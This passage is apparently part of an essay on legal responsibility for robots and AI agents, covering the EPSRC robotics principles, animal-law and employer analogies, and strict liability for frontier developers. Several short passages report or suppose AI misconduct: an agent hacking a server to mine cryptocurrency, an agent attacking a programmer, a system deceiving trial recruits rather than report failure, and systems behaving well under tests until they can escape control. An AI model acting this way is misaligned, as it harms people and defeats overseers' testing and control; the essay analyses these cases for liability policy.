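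Since 15 May 2026, another part of the Act has allowed companies to apply for permits to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, including on trials with nobody at the wheel. When Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used cars with ordinary private hire licences instead, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Under these licences, a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. At the time, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

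The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless passenger services, but that nowhere in Europe had them yet. The government grants the permits, but London's transport authority must consent to each one, and the committee wants that authority to grant them alone. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complicated roads. Witnesses had described cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and interacting poorly with emergency services.

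If one of Wayve's cars ran a red light today, the person in the driving seat would answer for it, as Pybus did in 1905. If the Secretary of State later authorised the same car to travel unwatched, the self-driving entity would answer for it instead, even if the software had not changed. The Act follows the recommendations of the Law Commissions, which, according to the law firm HFW, wanted accountability to pass from the individual in the driving seat to the party in control of the driving system. The car's agency matters to this change because it lets the person at the wheel stop watching the road. Whether the car can feel anything is irrelevant to the change, and the Secretary of State can authorise the car without finding out.

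## The British Principles of Robotics of 2010: rules for people, not robots

In 2010, a group of British researchers argued that every rule about robots should bind people. They met that September at an event held by two public funders of British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The participants came from technology, industry, law, the social sciences and the arts, and they wrote five principles for people who design, build, sell and use robots. The principles went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) republished them in a journal as *Principles of Robotics*.

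Nobody had asked the group for a document, but Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing. Officials feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted to turn attention to safety. This gave the group some reason to present robots as ordinary products. But the participants themselves insisted that robots are not responsible parties in law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do, even though they knew this would anger some of their colleagues.

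### Why the group rejected Asimov's laws

The best-known rules for robots came from the novelist Isaac Asimov. In his stories, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two rules.

Boden and colleagues had practical objections to Asimov's laws. A robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand instructions. Asimov's plots depend on loopholes in the laws. Their most important objection was that the laws address the robot as if it were a person, when the people who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law".

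The practical objections could weaken if robots become good at interpreting orders and anticipating harm. The last objection is about who should be responsible for the robot, so it would still apply to a robot that obeyed Asimov's laws perfectly.

### The five principles

In outline, the group proposed the following.

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one only or mainly to kill or hurt people, except for national security.
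2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, and the way people design them should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
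5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Bryson explains that the first three principles were meant to correct Asimov's three laws. The first, for example, replaces Asimov's rule that robots must not kill with a rule that people should not build robots for killing. Boden and colleagues compare robots to guns and knives. A farmer can use a gun to shoot pests, and a knife can spread butter or stab someone. Most societies allow both but control them where public safety requires it.

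According to Bryson, most of those present would have preferred a pacifist rule, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group did not want its first principle to be one that everyone knew to be false. She has since added that the exception covers war but not policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. This argument is weak because English law also lets people use reasonable force to defend others. A better reason to forbid armed police robots would be the danger they pose to the public, which does not depend on whether a robot has a self.

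The second principle makes both designers and users responsible. A robot that cares for a frail person might usefully record them all day and send the data to a hospital, but its designers have to weigh this against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Designers should also think ahead about robots that learn. Users may make a robot do things its designers did not foresee, and an owner may have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child.

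The third principle compares robots with household appliances and children's toys, which already have to meet safety standards. Bryson adds cars and power tools. She wants to stop manufacturers from avoiding liability by claiming that robots are unique by nature. The group also considered whether owners could fit a robot with defences against thieves and vandals, such as a built-in taser. An early draft allowed this, but the group deleted the phrase. The deletion made the principle stricter than existing law, under which a court would have asked only whether the owner had committed an offence such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

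The fourth principle prompted the most debate. Boden and colleagues accept that a robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet. They worry that once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge money to meet them. Bryson's example is an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. The Character.AI chatbots that allegedly told users they were real people would breach this principle.

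Some roboticists object that a companion robot has to deceive people to relieve their loneliness. Bryson replies that experiments could settle this, but she doubts that deception is necessary, because people become attached to fictional characters without believing they are real. Others object that the principle rules out robots that are more than ordinary machines. She answers that if such a robot existed, its maker could comply by telling users what it was. The principle would therefore still make sense if a robot had feelings, because it forbids only giving a false impression of them.

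### A register for robots

Applying the fifth principle requires a way to find the person responsible for a robot. Boden and colleagues considered two British models. The government's vehicle licensing agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, while dog and cat owners did not have to register at the time. They preferred a register like the one for cars because people might need to stop a dangerous robot quickly and might want compensation afterwards. Bryson gives the example of someone who finds that an empty car has crashed into their house. They can trace the owner through the number plate, and she argues that the same should be true of a robot.

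In 2010, cars had a stricter registration system than cats, even though cats are sentient. This makes sense if the purpose of a register is to identify who must pay for serious harm. The difference has since narrowed, as England now requires keepers to microchip dogs and cats and record their own details on a database.

The group left the design of the register open. It might cover every robot, or only those whose owner is not obvious, such as robots that roam the streets or work in schools. Alternatively, each robot could come with a searchable online licence that names its maker and the person who acquired it. Bryson notes that some countries have since adopted compulsory licensing for drones.

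A register of this kind is harder to apply to a software-only AI agent. A user can start many copies and delete them within hours, and the copies have no equivalent of a number plate. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), warns that AI agents now make transactions and publish material without a person approving each step, and that sometimes nobody can identify a responsible human.

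### The homunculus and the android

The legal scholar Jack Balkin took a similar position in a 2016 lecture, which he summarised on his blog, Balkinization. He calls the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside a robot or program the "homunculus fallacy". Businesses and governments are behind the program, and Balkin would direct the "laws of robotics" at them.

Balkin's first law gives the operators of AI systems special duties of good faith towards their customers, like those a doctor or lawyer owes. The second gives other businesses duties to the general public. The third forbids "algorithmic nuisance", the use of computing power to shift the harm from one's own activities onto other people. Balkin compares this to pollution. A factory owner may have to pay for smoke damage even though smoke has no intentions, and a lender whose algorithm wrongly marks thousands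 of people as bad risks could owe them compensation on the same basis.

Ayres and Balkin later applied this approach to areas of law in which intentions usually matter, including copyright, free speech and criminal law. If liability requires intention, a company might escape liability by giving an employee's job to a program that has no intentions. Their standards of reasonable care would close this gap because they depend on conduct rather than intentions. If a shop's chatbot assured a customer that a faulty heater was safe, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful shop would have let the chatbot answer that question without checks. The court would not consider whether the chatbot meant to deceive anyone.

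In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) question the view that AI agents lack intentions in the sense that matters to courts, citing experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate whether an AI system is a legal person from who is responsible for its conduct. A court could therefore find that a system had acted intentionally and still make its developer or user pay.

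This would help with the Law Commission's example of a company whose AI system learns to mislead investors. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company had taken enough care. Gervais and Nay might let a court treat the false statements as intentional and attribute them to the company. The penalties could differ, but a person or company would pay them in either case.

In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, the law professor Richards and the roboticist Smart (2016) describe a related mistake, the "android fallacy", which is the idea that robots are just like people and that human-shaped robots differ meaningfully from other robots. They object to the everyday laboratory habit of saying that robots have "eyes" or feel "scared", because lawmakers might take it literally. In a companion paper, Smart and Richards (2015) add that lawyers will write most of the legislation on robots, so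 the metaphors engineers give them matter a good deal.

Two warehouse robots of the same weight and speed can cause the same crush injury to a foot, even if only one has a face. But a robot's appearance can affect how people behave around it. The law professor Ryan Calo notes that soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save military robots. A safety regulator might therefore have good reason to consider whether a robot has a face, because that changes the expected harm, without assuming that the robot has a mind.

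Richards and Smart say that robots will remain tools for many years. But in a passage on Slashdot, they concede that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to connect its actions with the commands someone gave it, though they stress that the connection still exists. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the robot has free will, but it does not help a user predict what the robot will do next, just as knowing that a die's fall has physical causes does not help anyone predict the number.

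### Ownership and trust

Bryson has a different reason for keeping responsibility with people. She argues that people build and own robots, and that owning a person is wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is a person. She thinks it might be feasible to build a robot that suffers, but that doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes.

Under her argument, sentience therefore matters to what manufacturers may make, but not to how to protect bystanders from a robot that somebody has built anyway.

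In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. People trust a friend because of the friend's character and intentions, but they trust an airline because laws and procedures make it reliable. Schneier expects people to treat AI systems as friends when they are services, and the companies that run them to exploit the mistake. For example, an assistant might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the assistant's developer. He wants laws on transparency and safety, duties of loyalty like those of doctors and accountants, and AI models built by public bodies.

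Schneier would place all restrictions on the people and companies that control AI. "AIs are not people; they don't have agency", he writes, and some human is always responsible for what they do. He criticises lawmakers, including those in the EU, for trying to regulate AI systems rather than the humans behind them. That criticism is unfair to the EU, because its AI Act places its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems.

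Schneier's statement about agency was also too strong, since many AI agents now choose their own means to a goal. He allowed that his claim about human responsibility might not hold forever. But he did not need to deny that AI has agency, because he could have pointed out that companies build these systems, profit from them and can change them.

Schneier also compares AI to companies, which he describes as profit-maximising machines that people mistake for friends. The 2025 version of his essay traces a line from governments to corporations to AI (Schneier, 2025). The comparison creates a difficulty for him, because companies are not human beings either, yet he wants the law to restrict them directly. The law can do this because a company has money to pay fines and directors who can change what it does. A fine on an AI agent would achieve little because the agent usually has neither, which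 is a better explanation than that it is not a person.

### Consciousness as a distraction

In 2026 several writers argued that debate about AI consciousness helps companies avoid responsibility. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI accountability, did so in an August essay for MIT Technology Review. She thinks that executives who warn of uncontrollable AI and philosophers who want to protect it both encourage the view that nobody could be responsible for what it does. She uses "moral outsourcing", a phrase she coined in 2018, to mean describing AI in human terms to evade blame.

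Chowdhury mainly fears that AI systems will become legal persons. A company might then argue that its chatbot had acted like an employee who went beyond the job, and families like Sewell Setzer's might no longer be able to sue over a defective product. This is a serious objection to legal personality, but recognising that AI is conscious would not by itself let companies escape liability. The law recognises that dogs can suffer, and owners still have to pay for some of the harm their dogs do.

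Tech Policy Press' *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* describes how people who believe that AI is conscious may want to protect its welfare and then grant it rights, which could shield the models and hardware that companies control. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, see the same danger. They say that no test could settle whether AI is conscious, because interpreting the results always involves values, and that society should therefore choose not to treat AI as conscious in order to protect human rights. For example, if AI systems had a right to free speech, they could write without pause and drown out human beings.

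Naaman and Pasquale may be right about the politics, but the steps do not follow automatically. Welfare law protects a tiger from cruelty without giving it free speech or relieving its keeper of liability. Their proposal never to treat AI as conscious would also ignore an AI system's suffering if it could suffer. The argument from tigers and presses avoids this problem because it leaves open whether AI is conscious.

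### Does calling AI an agent shift the blame?

Experiments offer some support for the worry about language. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people how responsible various parties were for works like the AI-made portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. People who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility. The researchers then described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. Describing it as an agent reduced the responsibility that participants gave to the artist who used the system and increased the responsibility they gave to the technologist who developed it.

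Describing AI as an agent therefore shifted some responsibility from one person to another, as well as from people to the machine. For a dangerous product, this could be an improvement if the developer had more power than the user to prevent the harm. But the experiment was about art, and people may judge an injury differently.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) studied whom people blame when an AI system does something immoral. In one experiment, some participants read about an AI with human details such as a name, an age and a hobby. People who saw more of a human mind in the AI blamed it more. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

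If participants must divide a fixed amount of blame, any extra blame for the AI has to come from someone else. But a civil court can hold a company liable for a whole loss even if others contributed to it, so the result gives only limited support to the fear that human-like language lets companies escape liability. It may be more relevant to public opinion, or to a jury that has to divide responsibility into percentages.

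### "Robots are not just tools"

The psychologist and roboticist Tony Prescott replied to the British principles in *Robots are not just tools* (2017). He accepted that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but he thought the principles assumed too easily that this would remain true. Future robots might combine the properties of machines with psychological capacities that people had associated only with living things, and so belong to neither category. He also argued that people will treat robots as more than tools even when they know they are dealing with machines.

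If Prescott is right, the second principle needs a better basis than the claim that robots are tools. Animal law provides one, since a horse is more than a tool and its keeper can still be liable when it runs into a road. The principle could therefore still apply to robots with minds if its supporters based it on who can control the danger and who can pay for the harm.

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), Vincent Müller agreed with the direction of the principles but complained that they mix existing law with ethical proposals. A designer might read the third principle as optional advice, although a business that sells an unsafe product is already breaking the law. The second principle asks people to comply with the law "as far as is practicable", but impracticality is not normally an excuse for breaking the law. Müller also objected that the fifth principle refers to "the person"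 responsible, because the user, the seller and the manufacturer can all be responsible at once. He did not think autonomous robots relieve humans of responsibility, though he noted Prescott's point that people may one day want to give some of it to artificial agents.

Müller's distinction exposes a weakness in the commentary by Boden and colleagues, who write that if a robot causes damage, a human will be to blame. This is wrong as an account of the law. In the Law Commission's example of the household robot that injures an infant, everyone had taken reasonable care, so nobody would be liable in negligence. Refusing to blame the robot does not make a person liable, so legislators who want somebody to pay in such a case have to create strict liability or require insurance.

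Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, considered what happens when a robot takes over work from a responsible human. Someone else then has to take on the responsibility, and people may overlook this. She imagines a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink. It never spills anything or scalds anyone, and the patients are no longer dehydrated. But some now wet the bed, so staff fit catheters, and some of these patients become permanently incontinent. Others fall on the way to the toilet.

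The robot in this example has no defect in the ordinary sense. Its manufacturer may know nothing about how the ward manages patients at night, and the nurses may not have realised how much a human assistant noticed while handing out drinks. Boddington concludes that naming one responsible person may be unrealistic, and that makers and users should test robots together where they will be used. A register would help an injured patient find someone to contact, but it could not determine how much the manufacturer and the nurses should each have foreseen.

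### What agency changes

Boddington's robot could cause these problems with no feelings and very little agency, but more agency would make them harder. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) notes that the manufacturers of robots that learn often cannot fully foresee how they will behave. Agency therefore affects who can foresee or prevent an accident, while sentience alone does not. The arguments against the homunculus and the android are good reasons to ignore imaginary feelings, but they don't justify treating an AI agent like a knife.

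A knife goes where its user puts it, so its maker is rarely responsible for a stabbing. Suppose instead that a small firm tells an AI agent to find cheaper supplies overnight, and the agent takes 2,000 steps. An employee who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds,

or nearly 17 hours. The employee could still set a spending limit and approve each order before the agent placed it. But only the developer can test the agent on thousands of similar tasks and correct a fault for every customer at once. If the agent breaks into a supplier's database to compare prices, the firm may have had no reason to expect it, while the developer may have seen similar behaviour in testing.

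Comparing AI to a knife or a gun tends to place responsibility on the user, whereas comparing it to a household appliance places more of it on the maker. Boden and colleagues use both comparisons, and say that a designer and a user might share the fault if a design problem and the user's modifications together cause an accident. Their claim that only people can be responsible for a robot does not limit responsibility to its users. Someone who accepts this claim could consistently hold that the developer should pay for most of the harm an AI agent does.

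If AI systems have more agency, it might also be useful to write rules that they can follow. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws. Boden and colleagues had already accepted that people can design robots whose actions comply with the law. A developer who trains an agent not to break into databases can still be liable if the training fails, just like an owner who trains a dog not to bite.

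## Proposals to treat AI systems like dangerous animals

Several writers have proposed liability rules for AI modelled on animal law. They agree that a person or company should be liable for the harm an AI system does, but disagree about who should count as its keeper.

### Owners, users and developers

In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed in *Robots as Animals* that a robot's owner be responsible for it, much as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog. They returned to the idea a year later with a fourth co-author. Lior (2020) notes in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that they considered robots more predictable than wild animals and graded a robot's danger by the human need it was designed to meet.

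People who use AI agents usually own neither the model nor the computers it runs on, so ownership is a less sensible basis for liability than it is for a robot that somebody buys and keeps at home. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* therefore treats the user as the keeper. In its example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so a criminal court would probably convict neither. Under a new law based on the Animals Act 1971, the user would be liable if the agent belonged to a "dangerous species", which might include agents with known criminal tendencies and open-source models that nobody had tested for safety.

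*The AI Criminal Mastermind* concedes that users could escape liability if agents misbehave rarely and at random, because they would not know that their own agent was dangerous. But this combines two rules that the 1971 Act keeps separate. A tiger's keeper is liable even without knowing that tigers are dangerous, and knowledge matters only for animals such as dogs and horses. If Parliament listed a type of agent as dangerous, a user's ignorance would be no defence. Even under the rule for horses, it might be enough for the user to know that such agents sometimes break the law when they cannot reach a goal honestly, just as the Henleys only had to know that frightened horses bolt.

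In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil would make the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models liable. American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil thinks courts should treat building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as one of these activities, like keeping tigers or blasting with dynamite.

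Weil mainly objects that courts apply negligence law too narrowly. If someone runs over a pedestrian in a large SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose that OpenAI runs all the usual safety tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects that OpenAI would owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards would probably fail. A court would be unlikely to consider whether OpenAI should have released the model at all.

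Anthropic, another AI developer, favoured a weaker rule in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about a bill on frontier AI. Under that rule, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil replies that best practice may not be good enough, since Anthropic's own letter described AI safety as a young field in which researchers are still working out best practice. Under strict liability, a developer that knew its safeguards were the best available but still inadequate would have a reason to delay release.

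### When the harm is larger than the firm

Weil's other objection to Anthropic's rule is that a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose that a firm has assets of $10 billion and that its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Then

- expected harm = $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion
- expected liability = $10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million.

The firm can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is one hundredth of the harm it is expected to cause. That liability would be the same if the catastrophe were ten times worse. Suppose also that $200 million of extra safety work would halve the chance of a catastrophe. The work would prevent $500 million of expected harm but reduce the firm's expected liability by only $5 million, so a firm that cared only about profit would not do it.

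Compulsory insurance solves this problem for a tiger's keeper, but no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would award punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system manipulates people into taking part rather than report that it cannot recruit enough of them honestly, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted it to deceive anyone. Ordinary damages would cover the participants' injuries. Weil would add a sum for the danger that a system with the same fault might have waited for a better opportunity and done far more harm. A court deciding whether this was a warning shot would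 have to consider how the system pursued its goal, but not whether it felt anything.

The extra sum depends on how many warning shots occur for each catastrophe. Weil compares ratios of 1,000 to one and 10 to one. The table shows the results for the firm with $10 billion.

| | 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe | 10 warning shots per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of warning shots from this model | 1 | 0.01 |
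| Punitive damages needed for each | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Most the firm can pay for each | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected punitive damages | $1 billion | $100 million |

At the higher ratio, the firm can expect to pay for the whole risk. If the $200 million of safety work halved both the number of warning shots and the chance of a catastrophe, it would save the firm about $500 million, so the firm would do it. At the lower ratio, the same work would save only about $50 million, so the firm would skip it.

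The calculation assumes that whatever prevents warning shots also prevents catastrophes. But a developer might train its model to stop telling small, visible lies without removing the tendency that produced them, and so pay less in damages while the larger risk remained. Weil recognises that a more aware system might behave well until it could escape human control, and that punitive damages would do little if warning shots were rare. In that case he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

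Courts would also have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. If a judge estimated 10,000 such incidents per catastrophe instead of 1,000, the award in the example would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods of estimating these risks, and insurers would need those methods too.

Lawsuits cannot address some harms. Weil doubts that AI will do much damage through election interference, but notes that no individual voter could sue over it. He also cites Meta's release of Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download. If the release helped other developers catch up and made the leading companies rush out products carelessly, people harmed by those products could not sue Meta. A government that builds its own AI may be immune from lawsuits, or may care less than a company about paying damages.

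The United States has handled nuclear power differently. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the operator of a nuclear plant must pay after an accident, and regulators impose detailed safety rules. Weil rejects a cap for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas no regulator could yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe. A cap would reduce the developer's incentive to learn how to make the model safe.

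### Florida's pythons and abandoned robots

Strict liability also fails when nobody can find the keeper. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first Burmese pythons into Florida's Everglades decades ago. The snakes multiplied, and raccoon and opossum numbers there have fallen by 99 per cent. The state has nobody to sue, and no former owner could afford to repair the damage. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, expect some owners to abandon AI-controlled machines in the same way. A self-driving taxi, for instance, might keep collecting fares and paying for its own electricity after the company that owned it closed.

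Florida's permit system sorts wild animals into three classes. Nobody may keep a tiger or a chimpanzee as a pet. Keeping a wolf or an alligator requires a permit that costs $140 a year, and keeping most other wild animals requires a free permit or none. In 2021 the state's wildlife commission voted to list sixteen types of high-risk reptile, including the Burmese python. Since 2017 Florida has paid selected hunters an hourly wage to remove pythons, with a bonus of at least $50 for each snake longer than four feet and $200 for an active nest.

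Stone and Stone would adapt much of this to risky robots. Inventors, manufacturers and owners would need licences, and each machine would carry a tag identifying its registered owner. Releasing a dangerous machine without control could be a crime. Some robots might need a shutdown switch or parts that wear out, because an abandoned machine could otherwise keep working for much longer than a python lives.

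Under these proposals, owners would also pay in advance for catching an abandoned machine. The licence fee would go into a fund, and owners would get some or all of the fee back after disposing of the machine properly. If a delivery robot carried a $500 deposit, for example, an owner who left it on the street would lose the $500, which could pay someone to collect the robot. The authorities could check that an owner still controlled a machine by asking the owner to give it an instruction and seeing whether it obeyed in time.

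Florida's experience supports the deposit better than the bounty. Stone and Stone call the hunt "somewhat effective" but also describe it as a losing battle, fought without a fund that the original owners had paid into. They admit that classifying machines will be harder than classifying snakes. A python hunter knows that the snake cannot fly and has no venom, but someone sent to stop an unfamiliar robot may not know what it can do.

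Hunters in Florida must kill pythons humanely. This rule protects the snake and does not affect whether the state should remove it. Stone and Stone would not extend the rule to robots, even very intelligent ones, because they think humans and the more intelligent animals have a special status. If they are wrong, people might have a duty to shut down some robots humanely, but the case for tags and deposits would not change.

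### How far the comparison with animals holds

A species changes slowly, so a court can rely on what people have learned about tigers over centuries. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new version may have abilities and faults that the old one lacked. A list of dangerous models would therefore go out of date quickly. Listing dangerous features, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, would make more sense. But the lack of a long record does not count against strict liability. Lord Esher treated elephants more strictly than horses partly because English people had little experience of elephants.

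AI systems also differ from animals in that their accidents can happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 people each keep a tiger, and each tiger has a one-in-a-hundred chance of escaping in a given year. An insurer can expect about 100 escapes almost every year and set its premiums accordingly. Suppose instead that 10,000 firms use copies of one AI agent, and each year there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that some event, such as a change to a popular website, will make every copy fail. The expected number of accidents is still 100 a year, but the insurer will face either none or 10,000, so it must hold far more money in reserve or refuse to insure the agent.

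One advantage of shared faults is that an accident involving one copy can reveal a danger in all of them, as with driverless cars. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an AI agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. After that incident, users of similar agents had some reason to expect such behaviour. Such incidents make it easier to prove what a keeper knew. But the developer is likely to hear of them before most users do, so a rule based on knowledge would tend to put liability on the developer.

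A zoo can fence in a tiger to protect the neighbours and still exhibit it, but an AI agent that cannot use websites, email or payment systems can do little of the work people want from it. A user can still limit its spending or withhold passwords, but these precautions restrict the agent without confining it. Even a closed training environment may not be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an agent built at Alibaba that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, which its task did not require. Recapture is also harder, because a developer that has published a model's internal settings cannot retrieve every copy. Weil thinks the developer could still plausibly be liable for harm done with such a copy, even if someone had modified it somewhat.

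The most serious difference between an AI system and a tiger is that the AI system might recognise a test and change its behaviour because of it. A tiger may learn to open a gate, but it does not behave well during an inspection so that its keeper will move it to a weaker cage. If an AI system can recognise tests, a good record is poor evidence that it is safe. A rule like the traditional one for dogs, which often excuses the keeper until the first known attack, would then be dangerous if the first attack could be a catastrophe. The rule for tigers is better because it makes the keeper liable whatever the animal's record. But it applies only after the harm, so it can't replace tests and limits that a system would find difficult to evade.

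### Employer and employee

Lior prefers to compare an AI system to an employee, who can also plan and deceive. She relies on the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, which American lawyers call respondeat superior. Lior would give the AI system no rights or duties. It has no money for a court to take, so liability would pass to the person or company that controls it, whom she calls the principal. She borrows Jack Balkin's example of the golem, a clay creature in Jewish legend. The rabbi who makes a golem has to pay if it hurts someone.

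Lior has two main objections to the animal analogy. One is that the division between wild and domestic animals is arbitrary for AI. In a sense every AI system is domesticated, because people have trained it for a task, yet a system built for a harmless task may still behave unpredictably. She adds that the division makes little difference, since both kinds of animal usually lead to strict liability. But it can matter a great deal to the first person an animal injures, because a dog's owner, unlike a tiger's keeper, often doesn't have to compensate that person.

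Her other objection is that people make AI systems to serve human purposes, while animals have needs and desires of their own. This difference is real, but it does not explain why liability should differ. People also make dynamite for human purposes, and those who use it are strictly liable. In Weil's example of the clinical trial, the system deceives people because it is pursuing a goal that someone gave it.

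The employer analogy also has a gap, because on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of English law, an AI system cannot commit the wrong on which an employer's liability depends. A legislature could fix this by making the employer liable whenever a human employee who did the same thing would have been. Suppose that an AI agent at a hospital cancels the wrong patient's operation. The hospital would have to pay only if a reasonably careful clerk would have avoided the mistake, whereas a tiger's keeper would have to pay for harm the tiger caused even if nobody had been careless. Lior calls her rule strict liability, but this version would be strict only in that the hospital could not avoid paying by showing that it had been careful itself.

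A court would also have to decide who the employer is. The hospital gives the agent its tasks, as an employer does, but the developer trained it and can change its behaviour. Lior allows for several principals, and generally favours choosing the party best able to prevent accidents and insure against them. The same test is also the best way to choose an AI system's keeper, so the two analogies lead to the same argument about users and developers.

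### The case against strict liability

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig doubts that most AI products would meet the American test for abnormally dangerous activities. The second Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh, and he thinks only one clearly applies.

| Factor | Does it apply to AI products, on Rachum-Twaig's view? |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Probably not, since they are likely to be safer than products that people operate |
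| Likelihood of great harm | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes |
| The activity is uncommon | No, because AI will be everywhere |
| The activity is unsuited to its location | Sometimes, as when AI medical equipment treats a patient without supervision |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | No |

He wrote this in 2020, and his prediction that AI would become common has proved correct. But the result depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. Blasting is also uncommon, even though many people use the roads and tunnels it helps to build. Weil's proposal targets those few companies, so the fourth factor may support him. The first two factors are harder for him to establish because they depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

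Everyone agrees that tigers and dynamite are dangerous, because both have injured many people, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This disagreement is a stronger objection to the punitive damages Weil proposes than to ordinary strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer whose product turns out to be safe will owe little compensation, whatever a court believed about the risk. Punitive damages depend on the court's estimate of a harm that has not happened, and a mistaken estimate could bankrupt a company whose product was fairly safe.

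Rachum-Twaig's other main argument draws on a common economic justification for strict liability, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can best weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them. He suggests that there may be no such person for AI, because developers and users may be equally unable to predict what a system will do. Strict liability would then discourage developers from useful work without making them better at preventing accidents.

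He proposes a rule of presumed negligence instead. Those responsible for an AI system would have to monitor it, build in an emergency brake, and continue to support and repair it. If they failed to do so, they would be liable for the harm; otherwise, an injured person would have to prove negligence in the usual way. The proposal weakens his argument that nobody is well placed to reduce the risk, because a company that can monitor, stop and repair a system can prevent many accidents without predicting each one.

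Presumed negligence would still be hard on people with modest losses. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small firm's records, costing it $50,000, and expert evidence about the agent's design would cost $80,000. If the developer had met Rachum-Twaig's three duties, the firm would have no reason to sue, even with a good case. Under strict liability, it would have to prove only that the agent caused the loss. Some people think strict liability is unfair to a company that has done everything anyone could reasonably ask, but the alternative is usually to leave the loss with the injured person, who also did nothing wrong and did not profit from the agent.

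Weil responds to the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and that developers ought to slow down in that case. If an AI product is worth more than the harm it does, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the harm. This is a good answer when the benefits go to paying customers, but it does not fully meet McGinnis's objection, because much of the benefit may go to other people, as when an AI system helps to discover a treatment that every hospital can copy. Subsidies or prizes could reward developers for these wider benefits. Weil suggests both for safety research, which companies underfund because their competitors can use the results.

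A fund could compensate injured people without a lawsuit. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that lawmakers should not use strict liability just to avoid the difficulty of proving that a harm was foreseeable. It proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those that protect the financial system, funded at least partly by the AI industry. A scheme would pay people quickly when a lawsuit was hopeless or too expensive. The small firm that lost its records might recover its $50,000 without hiring an expert. But if every developer paid the same contribution, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one. To encourage safety, the scheme would have to charge more for riskier systems, so its managers would need the same risk estimates that Weil asks courts to make.

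## Legal personality for AI: the European proposal of 2017 and the laws that forbid it

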